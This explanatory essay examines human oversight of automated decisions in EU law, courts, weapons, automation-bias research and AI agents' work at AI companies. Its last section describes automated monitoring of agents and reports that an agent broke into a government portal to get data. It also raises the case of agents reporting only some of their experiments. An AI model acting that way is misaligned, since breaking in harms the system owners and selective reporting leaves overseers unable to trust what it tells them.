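The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves, whether or not they process personal data. It classes many uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some work in courts. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

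- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can relax this for police and border authorities. If a bank's software refused 1,000 applications in an hour while a trained supervisor watched for faults and could stop it, the bank might satisfy Article 14 but still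 breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament voted in June 2026 to change the timetable (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that the deadline is now December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education and migration, and August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The delay also covers credit scoring and hiring.

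Since February 2025, the Act has banned anyone in the EU from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban applies even if an officer approves the prediction. AI may still support an officer's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

### Why judges should be human

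Under the AI Act, software is high-risk if it helps judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, adds that AI can support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding by itself, and no article of the Act expressly forbids a machine to give judgment. The constitutions of the member states are therefore a more important obstacle to machines deciding cases.

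One argument that constitutions reserve judging for humans rests on their wording. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and the US Constitution lets federal judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour" and protects their pay, which a program does not receive. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned similarly that an author must be human under copyright law, because a machine cannot have a surviving spouse. The wording shows that the drafters assumed judges would be human, but it gives later generations little reason to keep human judges, since they can amend a constitution.

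The argument from independence is more fundamental. Judges have secure posts and salaries so that a government cannot punish them for a ruling. A ministry or company that maintained a judging program could alter thousands of rulings with one update, perhaps without the parties noticing. A court could reduce this danger by controlling the software and publishing every change, but someone would still have more influence over the outcome of cases than any single judge has now.

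Litigants also have a right to be heard, which requires the court to take in and consider their arguments. A program that accepts only figures and ticked boxes cannot do this. Whether a language model can depends on the earlier disputes about responding to reasons. Finally, judges make law as well as apply it. When a statute leaves a question open, the judge's answer may bind people who were not in court, and many constitutional lawyers think that only someone whose authority traces back to the citizens should give it. A legislature might try to give that authority to a program, but could not know in advance which new rules it was approving.

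None of these arguments requires a person to consider every court order, and in Germany a person does not always do so. A creditor can apply for a payment order, which the court's computers may process without anyone checking that the debt exists. The debtor then has two weeks to object. An objection stops the order, and either side can then take the dispute to a judge. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can obtain an order that allows enforcement. Because a judge considers the claim only after an objection, the procedure works badly for people who do not open their post.

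When a case does go before a judge, jurisdictions differ over how much the judge may rely on a machine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a commercial risk score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. French law is stricter. Since 1978, it has barred judges from basing a decision that assesses someone's conduct on automated processing that evaluates their personality.

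More recent rules deal mainly with chatbots. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts the use of AI for tasks such as summarising documents but advises against using it for legal analysis, and says judges are personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala in India forbade district judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. California's judicial council told the state's courts to adopt a policy on matters such as confidentiality, accuracy and bias by mid-December 2025 if they allowed generative AI.

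Parties who agree to settle a dispute outside court have more freedom. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that don't need an oral hearing. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it.

### Weapons and nuclear launch

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after a person has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons as to any other, so armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States have not agreed on a treaty specific to autonomous weapons.

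The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A ship's defensive guns may have to fire at approaching missiles before a sailor could consider each one, so the relevant judgement is the decision to switch the guns on. The directive also requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before the armed forces develop or use them.

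The word "appropriate" makes the rule workable for very different weapons, but it also makes violations hard to identify. A commander who releases a weapon over open sea for ten minutes exercises far more judgement about what it could hit than one who releases it over a city for a week, but the phrase does not specify how much judgement is enough.

In Peru in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement, not a treaty, and it includes no way to check compliance. It also leaves open how far a leader may depend on software. A president with a few minutes to respond to a computer's warning of an attack might draw on it as strongly as a lender draws on a SCHUFA credit score.

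Negotiations on other weapons take place under a 1980 UN convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, about 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

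The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Under such a ban, assigning an officer to supervise a forbidden weapon would not make it lawful.

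### The reasons behind the rules

Most of these texts state their purpose in their preambles or opening provisions. For California's law, the table gives the reason from the governor's statement, as quoted in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

| Rule | What it demands | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human at the final step; usually a human on request under the exceptions | Fair and transparent processing, with fewer errors and no discrimination |
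| UK Act of 2025, for most decisions | A human on request | None in the Act itself |
| California's law on dismissal | A human at the final step | AI should not come at the expense of workers and their families |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People able to supervise and stop the system | Reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| AI Act, ban on predicting crime from profiles | A ban | The presumption of innocence: people should be judged on what they have done |
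| AI Act, Recital 61 | A human at the final step | The rule of law and a fair trial; the risk of bias, error and opacity |
| US directive on weapons | Appropriate human judgement, not always at the final step | Fewer failures that lead to unintended attacks |
| US–China statement | A human at the final step | The risks of military AI |

None of these reasons is that machines cannot decide. Most concern mistakes and harm, so they depend on how machines perform compared with the people who would replace them. If a bank could show that its software made fewer errors and discriminated less than its loan officers, Article 22's stated reason would favour the software. The presumption of innocence is different, because even a perfectly accurate forecast would condemn someone for a crime he had not committed.

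Lawyers often also justify Article 22 on grounds other than accuracy. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects it with human dignity and describes it as protecting people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. On that view, people lose something under Britain's reform even if no decision gets worse, because they have to ask for the human attention that Article 22 was meant to guarantee.

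Article 22 of the GDPR has a forerunner in the data protection directive that the GDPR replaced. While preparing that directive in 1992, the European Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This is a practical reason to limit reliance on machines, but also a reason to doubt that putting a person at the final step is enough.

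## Does a human's approval make it a human decision?

A benefits officer has two minutes to approve or reject a program's recommendation to stop a claimant's payments. At that pace, she gets through 210 cases in a seven-hour day. Many laws require a person in her position, but if a decision requires a mind to weigh the case, her click shows only that a person was present, not whether she weighed it.

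### Approving without the reasons

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that someone in her position may not be exercising agency at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People exercise agency when they know the reasons for what they do and adopt them as their own. A bank employee does this when she sees that an applicant earns enough to cover his debts and lends because she thinks banks should lend to people who can repay.
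2. An opaque system does not show the reasons behind its recommendation.
3. So a person who approves the recommendation can give no reason except that "the AI said so".
4. She is then acting as an instrument of the system.

This seems to count against much of the ordinary trust between people. A patient who takes heart tablets on a cardiologist's advice often can't give much reason beyond the advice itself. Brand and Nannini could reply that doctor and patient are both human and so could swap roles and share their reasons, which in Brand and Nannini's view no machine can do with a person. But that reply is about the adviser, while the first step of the argument is about what the person taking the advice knows. A patient who doesn't know her doctor's reasons would, by that step, be the doctor's instrument, just as the officer is the program's.

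More plausibly, neither the patient nor the officer is an instrument if she has good reason to rely on the advice. The patient knows that cardiologists train for years and that this one has treated her well before. The officer could have a similar reason if she knew how often the program was right about cases like this. Step 3 is therefore too strong.

The argument is stronger when the adviser takes over the whole question. A judge who accepts an examiner's word about a fingerprint still has to reach a verdict. If the judge accepted a colleague's word for the verdict itself, he would not have decided the case, however wise the colleague. Likewise, the officer can let the program add up a claimant's income, but if it also settles whether the claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment, and the officer approves without looking, the officer has not considered the excuse. The same would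 be true if the recommendation had come from a human colleague.

Brand and Nannini's remedy is to give the officer an explanation that she can accept or reject. They concede that this works only if the explanation accurately describes what the system did, which is still disputed. Green (2021) reviews studies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and reports that explanations did not help people make better use of predictions. Some made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

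### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the habit of relying too much on a machine's output. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss something because the machine did not raise an alarm.

Recent experiments have mostly measured the first kind of error. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the American public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments.

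The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher than these rates. The people in both experiments had also formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas the benefits officer sees the recommendation first. If the program is wrong in 5% of cases, she has to spot about ten bad recommendations a day among 200 good ones.

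Unexpectedly, the medical experts gave up correct answers about as often with time pressure as without it, but under pressure their estimates were further from the truth. This is a descriptive result from a small number of errors, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it does, giving the officer more time would make her mistakes less serious but not necessarily rarer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. An office that lets staff approve with one click but requires a written explanation for each rejection should therefore expect too many approvals.

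Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. The survey suggests that many of the online workers had no incentive to check the advice, since they earn more by finishing quickly. The benefits officer knows her job better than the online workers knew their tasks, but if her manager counts cases per hour, she has much the same incentive to finish quickly.

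The evidence on prejudice is older and less encouraging. Green cites studies from several parts of the United States in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. He counts this as harmful, though a judge may properly consider things that the score leaves out. The studies also found that judges were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend. But Green also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

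### Green's case against oversight rules

Green collected 41 laws, bills and policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these documents call for, and that the rules therefore make matters worse by leading the public to believe that faulty systems are safe to use.

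Green's best example is the *Loomis* case, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. He points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge. If it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness apply again.

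Training can reduce automation bias, but Green doubts that it can remove the bias entirely. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Checking such a prediction can be harder than making one. Green would require an agency to justify in writing its choice of algorithm and its plan for oversight, with evidence that the oversight works. The agency could not use the system until the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it.

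The studies of experts weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, and he accepts that better methods might help, such as having people reach a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's. His case also depends heavily on whether people improve the results. But a claimant may want a person to consider her case so that she can explain something new and receive an answer, even if reviewers make slightly more mistakes on average. This is a good reason to keep a person, but it does not support the two-minute click, because the claimant never speaks to the officer, who would have no time to consider what she said.

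### Blame for the person nearest the machine

If the program wrongly stops someone's payments, the office can say that an officer made the final decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

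One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the tanks, so the operators inferred it from another tank, wrongly concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. The newspapers blamed human error. But managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks, and Elish argues that the managers, designers and regulators had all shaped what the operators could see and do.

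In a more recent case, Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and disciplined the officers. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the officers.

An operator can still deserve some of the blame. Elish does not deny that the workers at Three Mile Island made mistakes. She opens her article with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. It seems fair to blame the driver for looking away, and equally fair to ask why the company relied on one bored person to stay alert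 for hours. Blaming one does not clear the other. Elish's cases therefore differ from a responsibility gap, because there are people to blame and the public blames the one with the least control.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Campaigners and governments began to ask for "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons, without agreeing on what it was. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions:

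- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have behaved differently.
- Tracing: the outcome can be traced back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

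They adapted these from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. The reasons can be those of the designers or legislators instead of the operator. A program that pays a pension to everyone above a certain age could meet both conditions without anyone reviewing individual claims, as long as an official understands the program and takes responsibility for it. A person could also approve thousands of outputs that meet neither condition.

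Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven do not think control is enough to make a system good, because a system can faithfully follow bad reasons. Their account also leaves open whose reasons count when people disagree. A minister who wants to cut spending and a claimant who has been ill will give different answers. For a benefits office, the obvious source is the statute, which sets out what entitles people to payments and what excuses them.

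### The officer's two minutes

Suppose the program recommends stopping a woman's payments because she missed an appointment. The law excuses people who had a good reason, and page nine of her file is a letter from a hospital. The officer sees a one-page summary that does not mention the letter and approves the recommendation.

Tracking fails because the officer would have approved the same file without the letter, so the outcome did not depend on the fact that mattered. Tracing also fails, although many people were involved. The officer does not know how the program treats missed appointments. The developer knows that, but may know nothing about the two-minute limit. The manager who set the limit does not understand the program or know what is in the files.

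*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an office make sure its reviewers know they are allowed to override the system, and that their training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Overriding it should not harm their careers, even where managers measure output. When reviewers decide, they should be able to see how confident the system is, what led to its recommendation and where it is unreliable. These measures are sensible, but even with all of them, an officer who has two minutes would not have time to read as far as page nine.

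She would have more time for each case if she reviewed fewer of them. If the program recommends full payment in 189 of her 210 cases, the office could let it pay those without her review. She would then have 20 minutes for each of the remaining 21 in the same seven-hour day. She could read the whole file and write down a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation. A mistaken automatic payment would cost public money but would not leave anyone unable to pay the rent. But if a third of the recommendations were refusals, she would have 70 cases and only six minutes for each, and the office would have to hire more officers. Someone should also check a sample of the automatic payments, in case the program has been paying some people less than they are owed.

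Tracing would require an official who knows what kinds of mistakes the program makes, can change the time limit or switch the program off, and answers for the results. That official could test the reviewers by giving some of them a file with a hospital letter and others the same file without one. If both groups stopped payments equally often, their approvals would not be tracking the legally relevant reason. Under these arrangements, people would decide more of the cases, even though they would approve only a tenth as many as before.

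### Reviewers who run out of time

Software companies have detailed records of what happens when the work needing approval grows faster than the number of approvers. A developer usually submits each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 to double output with AI. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

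| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Some review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

As the number of pull requests grew, the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number that reviewers approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, so most of the extra pull requests got little of it.

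A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have considered it carefully, since there is little to write when nothing seems wrong. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't capture whether the code became harder to maintain. The company may also be atypical because it gave developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

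Studies of public code differ on how often people review changes made with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for changes with traces of AI, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. The gap may therefore depend more on who submits the changes than on how reviewers treat AI's work.

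### People set the goals, agents take the steps

AI companies now delegate more than coding to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the highest level, the AI would also identify the problem and put the solution into use without human involvement. Anthropic said that Claude did not do this in any of the work the company measured.

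Supervision on this scale is largely automatic. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitoring program screens every action before an agent carries it out. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and Mint reports that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. That is about one in 2,000 flagged records. Researchers also see the work of the agents they direct, so people look at far more than 50 cases a week, but they could not read everything.

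According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they make the final decision on whether to expand, halt or release a system. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each workday by a person. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence about who decides, because a one-sentence plan can determine a month's work.

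All of these figures come from the companies themselves. If they are accurate, people choose the goals and machines take many of the steps, and whether the decisions remain human depends on what the goals leave open. A researcher who asks an agent to rerun an experiment with a different setting leaves it little to settle. The person who asked OpenAI's agent for figures on Australian medical spending left it a great deal, because the request did not cover what to do if the figures were not public. The agent broke into a government portal. A person had chosen the goal, but the break-in was not a human decision, because nobody at the company decided that the agent should do it.

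People often delegate to one another in this way. When a manager tells an assistant to cut costs and the assistant drops a supplier, the assistant, not the manager, has decided which one to drop. If the assistant is a machine that cannot decide in the full sense, nobody has decided to drop that supplier, although the manager can still be asked to answer for it. Under the tracking condition, she keeps more of the decision if the assistant takes account of the reasons she would have considered, such as a promise to a small firm, or stops to ask her when her instruction doesn't cover a situation.

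Choosing goals also depends on what the agents report. If they run ten experiments and describe three, a researcher who picks the most promising result has chosen among three. Like the head of a laboratory with human staff, she can ask about the other seven if she has time and can understand the answer. The number of interventions at OpenAI suggests that its researchers still do a good deal of this kind of checking. If that number falls, the agents may need less correction or people may have stopped checking, and nobody could tell which from the number alone.
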